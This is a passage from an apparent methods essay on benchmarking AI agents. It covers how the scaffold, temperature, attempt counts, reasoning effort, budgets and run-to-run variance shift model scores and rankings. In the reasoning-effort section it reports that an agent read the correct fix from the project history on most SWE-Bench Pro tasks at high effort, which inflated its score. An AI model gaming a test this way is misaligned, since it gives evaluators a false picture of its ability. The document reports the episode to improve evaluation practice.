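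### Three models in three scaffolds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that when models are closely matched, the scaffold often affects scores on long tasks more than the model does. To test this, they ran GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, sampled to keep the benchmark's mix of difficulty. They ran each model twice in each of three scaffolds, with at most 50 steps per task.

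The minimal scaffold keeps the entire history in the prompt and doesn't retry failed tools. The improved scaffold summarizes older steps, offers fewer tools with shorter descriptions, and retries temporary failures. The full scaffold adds a check after every step, detects repeated actions, and can return to an earlier state. These are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average | Best |
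|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | **65.5** | 58.2 | **65.5** |
| GPT-5.4 | **55.0** | 58.5 | 63.5 | **59.0** | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | **59.0** | 60.5 | 57.2 | 60.5 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 | |

GPT-5.4 scores highest with the minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 with the improved one and GLM-5.1 with the full one. GPT-5.4 also has the highest average across scaffolds, while GLM-5.1 has the highest single score. An evaluator with all nine scores could still defend any of the three models as the winner, depending on the estimand.

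The variance of the nine scores, which is their average squared distance from the overall mean of 58.1, splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{19.0}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{0.6}_{\text{models}}+\underbrace{16.7}_{\text{scaffolds}}+\underbrace{1.8}_{\text{interaction and noise}}$$

The units are squared points, and the parts add up to 19.1 only because of rounding. The models' part is the variance of the three row averages, and the scaffolds' part is the variance of the three column averages. The remainder measures how far each score is from what its row and column averages predict. For example, GLM-5.1 is almost exactly average overall, and the full scaffold adds 5.1 points on average. GLM-5.1 should therefore score 63.2 with the full scaffold, but it scores 2.3 points more.

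Zhang, Xu and colleagues summarize the grid with a ratio of 7.8. They calculate how much each model's score varies across scaffolds and average over the models, which gives 18.5. Then they calculate how much scores vary across models within each scaffold and average over the scaffolds, which gives 2.4. In terms of the three parts, the ratio is

$$\frac{16.7+1.8}{0.6+1.8}\approx 7.8.$$

The ratio shows that an engineer who could change only one thing would have gained more from moving to the full scaffold than from changing models. It is also a reason not to compare scores from different papers, which often use different scaffolds. But it doesn't measure how much the choice of a shared scaffold could change the models' rankings. Nearly all of the numerator is the scaffolds' main effect, which cancels when both models run in the same scaffold. If every score in the full scaffold were ten points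 higher, the ratio would rise from 7.8 to about 31, but no ranking would change.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in several scaffolds on nine benchmarks, provides a similar case. It compared a specialized coding scaffold with a general-purpose one on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% with the general-purpose scaffold, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so changing the scaffold did not affect Claude's 22-point lead.

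The interaction threatens rankings when it is large relative to the differences between models. In the grid, the interaction is 1.8 and the differences between models are 0.6. The three models are so close on average that a moderate interaction is enough to reorder them.

### Whether the reversals exceed the noise

Zhang, Xu and colleagues count six reversals. There are three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds, which makes nine chances for the order of two models to change between two scaffolds. They also publish the separate runs, which make it possible to check how many of the six could be noise:

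| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52, 53 | 57, 56 | 66, 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55, 55 | 59, 58 | 64, 63 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52, 52 | 59, 59 | 61, 60 |

No pair of runs differs by more than one task. These differences imply a standard error of about 0.4 points for a two-run average and about 0.6 for the gap between two averages. GPT-5.4 led GLM-5.1 by 2.5 and 2.0 points in the two simpler scaffolds but trailed it by 2.0 in the full one, so the reversal from either simpler scaffold to the full one is much larger than the noise. The reversal between GLM-5.1 and Kimi from the improved scaffold to the full one is also much larger than the noise.

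The other three reversals depend on two half-point leads. Both were ties in the first run, which leaves only three strict reversals. The second run has six. Kimi's win in the improved scaffold is one of the uncertain results. However, run-to-run noise accounts for less than 0.1 of the interaction's 1.8 squared points of variance, so the interaction as a whole isn't an artifact of noise.

The runs agree surprisingly well for agents that take up to 50 steps and sample their output at random. If only ten of the 100 tasks had each had a 50% chance of being solved, the chance that all nine pairs of runs would differ by at most one task would be about 1 in 500. Two runs per pair may therefore understate the noise.

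Even with no noise between runs, the grid would show reversals only on these 100 tasks. If GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 got different results on ten tasks in the full scaffold, the standard error of their gap over similar tasks would be about 3.2 points, more than GLM-5.1's 2-point lead. The grid is good evidence that the order changes on these tasks, but it only weakly supports conclusions about which model is better at fixing software in each scaffold.

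### Why estimates of the scaffold effect differ

Other studies have found scaffold effects from almost nothing to more than 50 points. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) preregistered a test of five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, whose questions require browsing, reading files and running code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) measured how often four models followed banking rules in 156 simulated customer cases. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) compared its own scaffold for small models with three others.

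| Study | Models × scaffolds | Largest gap between scaffolds for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 8 points |
| Huyut | 4 × 5 | 11.5 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 13 |
| Epoch AI | Not a full grid | 15 |
| Starace | 5 × 3 | 28 |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 × 7 | 39 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Not a full grid | 48 |
| Wang and Huang | 4 × 4 | At least 55 |

Epoch AI's figure is for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI found 11 points for GPT-5. The leaderboard's 48 points are for OpenAI's o4-mini. I take both sources' figures from Zhang, Xu and colleagues.

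Much of the spread comes from how different the scaffolds are. The leaderboard's two scaffolds had different purposes, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues built theirs to range from bare to complete. The seven scaffolds in *Harness-Bench* are all finished products, such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, and for nine of the ten models the best and worst scaffolds were only 5.0 to 9.5 points apart.

The models matter as well. The exception in *Harness-Bench* was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. The 55-point lead is Mingbird's over the strongest of its three rivals, with a Gemma model of about two billion parameters, small enough for a laptop. In the other scaffolds, models often never started a task or abandoned it, whereas Mingbird prevents a model from finishing while required files are missing. Wang and Huang were testing their own product on their own tasks, and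 had tuned one of Mingbird's mechanisms on one of those tasks. In a replication on 18 new tasks with the same model, Mingbird still led the strongest rival by 52 points and the weakest by 82. With a four-billion-parameter model, its lead over the strongest rival was 7 points and might have been luck.

The evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. Yao and colleagues found this pattern across their ten models. Starace had predicted it too, but the results went the other way on GAIA's harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, had the largest gap between scaffolds.

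Opus scored 56% in ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, and 84% in a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The 84% excludes 43 of 258 attempts in which Anthropic's interface returned an error that the software couldn't handle. Counting those attempts as wrong would halve the gap, from 28 points to 14. The errors arose when a model tried to fetch web pages, so the excluded attempts may not be typical. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a full web browser where they had a search tool, so the gap can't be attributed to the division of labor alone.

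The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is more informative. With the faulty attempts excluded, Opus did about equally well in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26 points higher with the planner, actor and rater than with a planner followed by an executor, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points lower. It is therefore doubtful that the headline number of 28 reflects scaffold structure, but the effect of changing scaffolds does depend on the model.

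Chance inflates these best-to-worst gaps too. In Huyut's study, each rate has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Five equally good scaffolds would show a range of about 5.6 points on average if their errors were independent, and somewhat less here because every scaffold faced the same cases. Two of the four models had ranges of 1.9 and 3.8 points, no more than chance would produce. The model with the 11.5-point range was qwen3.8-flash-next, and its range was highly significant in a test on that model alone. It ranked first of the four models when a second copy of it reviewed each action, and last when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its prompt. Huyut still calls the overall evidence for an interaction suggestive (p = 0.07).

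Vats and Golev's study used 50 tasks, so its standard errors are about 7 points. The differences it found, 0 to 8 points, are consistent with no effect or with an effect of 10 points or more. Qwen 3.6 Plus beat MiniMax M2.5 in all three scaffolds.

With either model, however, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose in that study. A buyer would care more about this than about a few points of accuracy, though some of the difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's total works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn. That is too low if each turn resends the conversation so far, so Goose may not be counting the repeated text. Other studies found smaller but still large differences in cost. In Li and colleagues' results, GPT cost $4.66 per Terminal-Bench task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it also scored lower.

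The choice of models also determines whether scaffolds look more important than models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were almost equal (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). That suits their argument, which concerns closely matched models, but it also guarantees a small number for the models' part of the variance. The published grid in *Harness-Bench* splits in the same way:

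| Grid | Models | Scaffolds | Interaction and noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 3 models | 0.6 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| Yao and colleagues, 8 strongest models | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Yao and colleagues, all 10 models | 27.3 | 5.9 | 19.9 | 0.5 |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues wrote that a crossed experiment with comparable models would falsify their thesis if scores varied more across models than across scaffolds. For the eight strongest models in *Harness-Bench*, scores vary about as much across models as across scaffolds. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports a similar result on another benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, where the choice of scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. Whether the scaffold matters more than the model thus depends on which models and scaffolds are compared.

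The interaction is the more stable finding because it appears in all three rows. It doesn't always change which model ranks first. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven scaffolds and second in the other, but Kimi-K3 was ninth of ten in Claude Code and tied for third in OpenCode.

### Designs that answer both questions

The easiest way to serve both buyers and researchers is to publish two scores for every model, one in a shared scaffold and one in the model's own, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. If the same model leads on both, most readers don't need to choose between the scores. If different models lead, readers can use the score that matches their decision.

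Running both tracks can show that the leader changes, but not why. Suppose Claude trails GPT in the shared scaffold but leads when each model runs in its developer's own. Claude Code may be a better scaffold for every model, or it may suit Claude in particular. To find out which, evaluators need to run GPT in Claude Code and Claude in Codex as well, if the software allows it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend this two-by-two grid of models and scaffolds as the minimum.

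A larger grid, with every model tested in every scaffold, supports all the estimands. Readers can look up the results for a single scaffold, average a model's scores across scaffolds, take its best score, or keep only the scaffolds they could use. Scaffolds that work with only one company's models leave gaps in the grid. Li and colleagues handled this by crossing five models with four open scaffolds and adding Codex and Claude Code as entries outside the grid.

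Evaluators should publish the individual scores, because summaries can hide the interaction between model and scaffold. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) averages five models' ranks across two shared scaffolds, but it also shows the rank in each scaffold. It treats only seven of the ten pairs of models as resolved. To estimate uncertainty, *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly resamples the tasks, keeping all of a task's results together across every model, scaffold and repetition. A hard task then lowers all the scores in a resample at once, so shared difficulty doesn't show up as a difference between models.

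Resampling tasks captures only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Generalizing to other scaffolds also requires testing enough of them. In the three-by-three grid, GPT-5.4 leads GLM-5.1 by 0.8 points on average, but the three gaps vary so much that a 95% interval extends about 6 points to either side. Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because it treats three versions of one design as a random sample. *Harness-Bench* provides much stronger evidence of a lead across scaffolds, because GPT-5.6 Sol beats the related model Terra in all seven it tests. The lead ranges from 1.9 to 5.2 points and averages 3.2, give or take 1.0.

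An own-scaffold track also needs a rule for choosing the scaffold, since picking the highest of seven scores brings back the selection bias described earlier. Yao and colleagues avoided this by choosing each model's scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another. Compared with a well-chosen single scaffold for all models, this barely changed the mean score (by at most 0.14 points) but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points.

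The cost of a grid varies widely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues spent about $216 in API charges on their nine cells. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude in PI cost $20.28 per task, or nearly $1,300 for a single cell of 63 tasks. An evaluator who can't afford every cell could run all models in one shared scaffold, then test only the top two or three in each of the scaffolds buyers are most likely to use. The top models usually have the closest scores, so their order is the most likely to change with the scaffold.

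## Decoding settings, reasoning effort and compute budget

After fixing the scaffold and prompt, an evaluator must still choose how much randomness to allow, how many attempts each model gets, and how many tokens, dollars or minutes it may use. Any of these choices can change which model scores higher.

### Temperature

Recall that the probability of drawing token $i$ is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, where $z_i$ is the number the model assigns to the token and $T$ is the temperature. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends on $T$:

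$$\frac{p_i(T)}{p_j(T)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{z_i-z_j}{T}\right)=\left(\frac{p_i(1)}{p_j(1)}\right)^{1/T}.$$

Lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.5 squares the ratio. Here is the effect on three tokens:

| Token | $T$ near 0 | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| Second | 0% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Third | 0% | 2% | 10% | 19% |

Temperature zero is one more configuration with its own scores, not a neutral baseline, even though it seems to remove luck by always taking the most likely token. Suppose every answer is a single token. At $T=1$, one model gives the right answer with a probability of 60% on every item, and another always solves the same 70% of the items, so the second model leads. At $T=0$, the second model still scores 70%, but the first scores 100% because the right answer is always its most likely token. A score at temperature zero therefore measures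 how often the right token is the most likely one, which can differ from how often a user at another temperature gets the right answer.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably remove chance variation in scores. Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) found in *ReasonBENCH* that scores varied between runs about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7.

Temperature may have little effect on accuracy for models trained to follow instructions. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) ran three open models on 240 arithmetic problems at four temperatures from 0 to 1. Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy stayed between 30.1% and 30.4%, and Qwen2.5-3B's between 11.5% and 12.1%. OLMoE-7B, which had no instruction training, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%, a drop of only about five problems. The models ranked in the same order by accuracy at every temperature.

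Evaluators disagree about whether to use one temperature for all models. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) ran every model at temperature zero, while *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) kept each provider's or scaffold's defaults. Using the same temperature does not make models' sampling equally random. If one model's logits $z_i$ are exactly twice another's, it has the same probabilities at $T=1$ as the other has at $T=0.5$.

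For comparing models as people use them, each developer's recommended temperature is usually a better choice than one common temperature, since many users never change the setting. A developer could recommend whatever temperature scores best on a particular benchmark, so evaluators should accept only a general recommendation published before the test. A common temperature makes more sense for studying how models respond to temperature itself, and researchers doing this should test several values.

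### One attempt, several attempts or a vote

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model solves item $i$ in one attempt. Averaged over $N$ items, the chance of solving an item in a single attempt is pass@1, and the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is pass@k:

$$\text{pass@1}=\frac1N\sum_i p_i,\qquad \text{pass@}k=\frac1N\sum_i\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

A majority vote instead submits the most common of the $k$ answers. Some benchmarks also report pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. Two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly on the other measures:

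| Estimand | Solves every item half the time | Always solves the same half |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@10 | 99.9% | 50% |
| pass^10 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Vote of 10, same wrong answer each time | 50% | 50% |
| Vote of 10, wrong answers all different | 99% | 50% |

The 99.9% is $1-0.5^{10}$. The vote depends on how the model fails, because scattered wrong answers rarely outnumber the right one.

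To estimate pass@k, an evaluator runs $n\ge k$ attempts on an item and counts the $c$ correct ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an estimator that is right on average:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct answer. Each group fails completely with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, so the expected value of the share is also $(1-p_i)^k$. Substituting the observed success rate $c/n$ for $p_i$ in $1-(1-p_i)^k$ gives estimates that are too low on average. For example, with $p_i=0.5$ and $n=k=2$, the true value is 0.75. The estimator gives 0 for no successes and 1 for one or two, which averages 0.75 over repeated samples. Substituting $c/n$ gives 0, 0.75 or 1 for zero, one or two successes, which averages 0.625.

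This bias shrinks as $n$ grows, so it can distort comparisons between models with different numbers of attempts. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that StarCoder's developers used 200 samples for open models but 20 for models behind an API. A different mistake is to compute pass@k from the average pass@1 instead of item by item. For the model that always solves the same half, this would give a pass@k of 99.9% instead of 50%.

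Pass@k is the right estimand if something, such as a test suite for code, can recognize a correct attempt, or if an attacker needs only one success. Otherwise it includes gains that users can't get. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents organize scattered information into hierarchies, choosing the best of three runs with the answer key raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score by 4.5 points. A majority vote without the key raised it by 0.5 points and used three times as many tokens as a single run. If an agent must work every time, the right estimand is pass^k.

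Ten attempts also use more compute than one unless they share a total budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert questions, ten attempts raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the six models did worse with ten short attempts.

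### Scores as curves over budget

Evaluators can measure a model's score at many token budgets from one set of long runs. A run that first succeeds after $\kappa$ tokens counts as a failure at budgets below $\kappa$ and as a success at budgets of $\kappa$ or more. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, recommends this approach because every point on the curve of score against budget comes from the same runs. But a curve built this way can't fall as the budget grows, and a model told it had a small budget might have worked differently.

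In AISI's tests of hacking skills, a low token budget understated what agents could do. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the company Irregular, reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

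AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the same effect with time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model solves 80% of the time. For the best recent models, it rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the budget affects the gap between models as well as their scores.

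Larger budgets help much less on some other benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues compared the upper end of usual published budgets with much larger ones, averaging over six models:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
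| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The budget less than doubled on the two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, so the small gains there are unsurprising. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, is more informative because a budget 625 times as large barely helped. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

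The study also let models submit many answers per run and counted a run as successful if any answer was right. Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam therefore resembles the gain from pass@k. Counting only the first or last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million had almost no benefit for some models. This is weaker evidence against AISI's results than it seems, because it covers only one doubling, while AISI's time horizons cover more than four.

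### When more effort doesn't help

Reasoning effort produces a different kind of curve, because changing the setting changes how the model works and can lower its score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Its abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, and Sun and colleagues repeat this claim. But the paper's count of 21 out of 36 includes combinations where accuracy didn't change, so it doesn't show that accuracy fell in most of them.

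Chance could also explain the count. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 15 would occur about 40% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that more effort didn't reliably help those agents, but weak evidence that it harmed them. The high setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

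Results from late 2026 are more favorable to high effort, with exceptions. On *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated organization, going from low to the highest effort added 26.3 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13.5 for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found gains of 2.7 to 5.7 points for five of six models, but Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 3.7. On tasks that required noticing a problem nobody had assigned, Kimi made 54 tool calls per run at high effort, down from 89, and read less of the shared workspace that contained the problem.

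A small drop in score at a higher effort level can be noise. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, the next level up. At xhigh it failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved five it had failed, which could easily happen by chance with one run per task.

Higher effort can also raise a score because the agent looks up the answer more often. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contained each software project's history, including the correct fix. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's xhigh score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

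Effort levels with the same name mean different things across models. Some developers train a model to follow an effort instruction, while others cut off its reasoning at a limit. Two models set to "high" therefore share little more than the setting's name. Even within one model, a lower level doesn't always cost less. On Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, running with reasoning off cost 4.58 times as much as running at low effort, because the agent made 21.5 model calls per task instead of 5.4.

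### Prompts can matter more than budget

A budget curve measured with one prompt may not hold for another. *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied models that start with a fully masked answer and fill in the tokens over many steps, in any order. Decoding methods differ in how many tokens they fill in at each step. Using more steps takes more compute but usually gives better answers.

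The ranking of seven decoding methods changed with the prompt template. Kendall's tau between templates averaged 0.539 for one model and 0.477 for another, which means that about a quarter of the method pairs changed order between templates, assuming no ties. Many of the methods scored within a point or two of each other, so small changes in score could reorder them.

The templates had a much larger effect on accuracy. On GSM8K, the arithmetic test, one template gave 78.47% accuracy in 48 steps, while another with the same meaning gave 67.85% in 57 steps. More steps consistently raised accuracy within each template. An evaluator who tested one decoding method with the better template and another with the worse one could easily credit the method with a gain that came from the prompt. Ordinary language models may be less affected, since the one in the study, Qwen3-8B, varied much less between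 templates.

### When two curves cross

Guedes de Souza and Panisson tested four open models with answer limits ranging from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens. At 512 tokens, GPT-OSS led by 2.6 points, which could be chance, and at 1,024 it led by at least 12 points.

When curves cross like this, neither model is better at every budget. The evaluator should publish both curves and the range where the lead changes, here 256 to 1,024 tokens, so readers can find the result for their own budget. A single score requires weights on the budgets, just as an average over prompts requires weights on the templates. Weighting the tested budgets equally would be arbitrary. Four of the seven limits in this study are 512 tokens or less, so an equal average would favor models that answer briefly.

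Some differences between models at low token budgets arise because the limit cuts off their answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS scored highest of four models at 4,096 tokens, with about 71%, but Qwen-3 32B led with 86.7% on the problems where all four finished their answers. Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider both comparisons legitimate, because the first measures the ability to answer within the budget and the second measures the ability to answer given enough tokens. However, the problems that all four models finished are probably easier than the rest, so measuring what Qwen can do with enough tokens requires a higher limit.

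### Four rules for matching budgets

An evaluator who wants to compare models at one point on each curve can match them by tokens, cost or time, or run each at its maximum. Suppose two invented models, C and D, score 40% and 52% with 1 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget adds 10 points for C and 4 for D. C's tokens cost four times as much as D's, but C produces them twice as fast. C can use at most 16 million tokens and D 64 million. The first three rows of the table start from C's score with 8 million tokens:

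| Rule | C | D | C minus D | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | 70 (8 million) | 64 (8 million) | +6 | Which model achieves more with the same number of tokens? |
| Equal cost | 70 (8 million) | 72 (32 million) | −2 | Which model should a buyer with a fixed budget choose? |
| Equal time | 70 (8 million) | 60 (4 million) | +10 | Which model achieves more before a deadline? |
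| Each at its maximum | 80 (16 million) | 76 (64 million) | +4 | What can each model do when cost and time hardly matter? |

Giving models **equal tokens** is useful for tracking progress, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend matched budgets over a wide range for comparing generations of models. But models divide text into tokens differently, a large model uses more computation per token than a small one, and scaffolds may count tokens differently. A low limit also favors models that reason briefly. When *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) limited the tokens available to six models, those that had used fewer tokens without a limit tended to lose less accuracy.

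**Equal cost** can give a different set of leading models than equal token use. In Kapoor and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.1 was among the models with the best accuracy for their token use on three of eight benchmarks, but among those with the best accuracy for their dollar cost on only one. At the time, its input tokens cost 12 times as much as GPT-5's.

**Equal time** is the hardest rule to apply, because speed depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is. Kapoor and colleagues didn't compare speeds because they ran many tasks at once, and providers' rate limits would have distorted the times. Time can still be the largest expense. Sun and colleagues valued a user's waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, and found that it made up more than 80% of the total cost in all three setups they compared for GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench. This assumes the user does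 nothing else while the agent works, which is unlikely for long tasks.

Comparing **each model at its maximum** suits safety testing, where a determined attacker may be willing to pay for it. The highest effort level doesn't always give the best score, so the evaluator has to test lower levels as well. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

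Running every model at its default settings satisfies none of these rules. On one group of tasks in *InfoOrgBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.2 points below GPT-6.1 Sol but used about a fifth as many tokens. With an equal token budget, Sonnet might have led or might not have improved at all, and the two scores alone don't show which.

### When prices change

One objection to cost-matched comparisons is that prices change quickly. For example, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. If C's price fell by 80%, its tokens would cost 0.8 times as much as D's, so C's 8 million tokens would cost as much as 6.4 million of D's. With that many tokens, D would score 62.7%. C would go from trailing by 2 points to leading by 7.3, even though neither model had changed.

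This is a good reason to put a date on the comparison, but not to abandon it. A buyer pays today's prices, and a token-matched comparison doesn't show which model is the better purchase. The evaluator can make the result easy to update by publishing the input, cached and output token counts for each run. Anyone can then multiply these counts by the new prices and find the new match on the curves, if the tested budgets cover it. Sun and colleagues keep token counts separate from prices for this reason.

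Updating results for new prices doesn't work if the evaluator stopped the runs at a dollar limit. After a price cut, the same money would let the model continue past the point where its run ended, and nobody knows whether it would have succeeded. Evaluators should therefore set generous limits in tokens and calculate the costs afterward.

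## Repeated runs, seeds and sources of variance

Even in a fixed configuration, a model's score usually changes from one run to the next. Averaging over more runs reduces this variation, but the same money may be better spent on more items or more configurations, depending on where the variation comes from.

### Sampling seeds and training seeds

A sampling seed fixes the random draws of tokens in a run. A training seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the model's initial weights and the order of the training data. Training twice with the same method but different seeds produces two different models.

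Someone choosing between two released models needs only sampling seeds, because the weights already exist and won't change. Someone comparing two training methods needs both kinds. Suppose models trained by one method differ with standard deviation $\sigma_T$, and repeated runs of one model differ with standard deviation $\sigma_R$. With $t$ trained models per method and $n_r$ runs of each, the difference between the two methods' averages has the variance

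$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_T^2}{t}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{t\,n_r}\right).$$

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between models trained with the same method and 2 points between runs of the same model. If two methods are compared using one model each and a hundred runs per model, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.8 points. Using ten models per method and running each once reduces the standard error to 1.3 points with a tenth of the runs, but requires training ten times as many models. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites work from 2018 in which variation between runs made reported improvements in deep reinforcement learning hard to interpret.

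### Variation at temperature zero

Temperature zero removes the random draw, but the numbers $z_i$ that a model assigns to tokens can still change slightly between runs. Computers round each intermediate result, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in an order that can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests they are processing. If two tokens are almost tied for the highest $z_i$, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and all later tokens then follow from a different text.

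Potamitis and colleagues list other possible causes. In some models, for example, each token passes through only a few of the model's parts, and the choice of parts can vary. They didn't test which cause matters most.

The grader's labels may vary too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A grader model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed between seeds for 5–12% of requests at temperature 0 and 13–24% at temperature 1. For one model, the grader alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature 0.

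### Serving providers

For open models, Epoch AI found that the serving provider caused more variation in results than anything else. It ran several models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs each, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers rejected calls because of rate limits, and others returned empty or truncated answers. One provider never received the reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. The recently released GLM-4.6 had more of these problems than the established Qwen3.

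Epoch AI counted a call as wrong if it still failed after retries, though it doesn't do this for the scores it publishes. Part of the variation between providers therefore reflects their availability rather than the quality of the answers. The programming interface can also affect scores. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

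More runs don't fix these problems, because repeated runs through a provider that cuts answers short will converge on a score that is too low. The error also doesn't cancel in a comparison if the other model runs on its own developer's servers. An evaluator can look for such errors by trying to reproduce a known score before testing anything new, as Epoch AI does.

### How much scores vary between runs

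Scores vary most on small benchmarks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, based on nine small reasoning models run with 20 seeds each on three mathematics tests. Two of the tests, AIME'24 and AMC'23, have only 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 or 2.5 points.

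The upper figure of 15 points is probably too high. If a model solves each of 30 problems independently, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points. The paper's own results table, based on ten seeds, has no standard deviation above 9.0. The 15 points may be the distance between the best and worst seeds. Even a standard deviation of 5 points makes a single run nearly useless for comparing similar models. The paper's advice to use at least ten seeds on tests this small is sound, because averaging ten seeds reduces a standard deviation of 5 points to 1.6.

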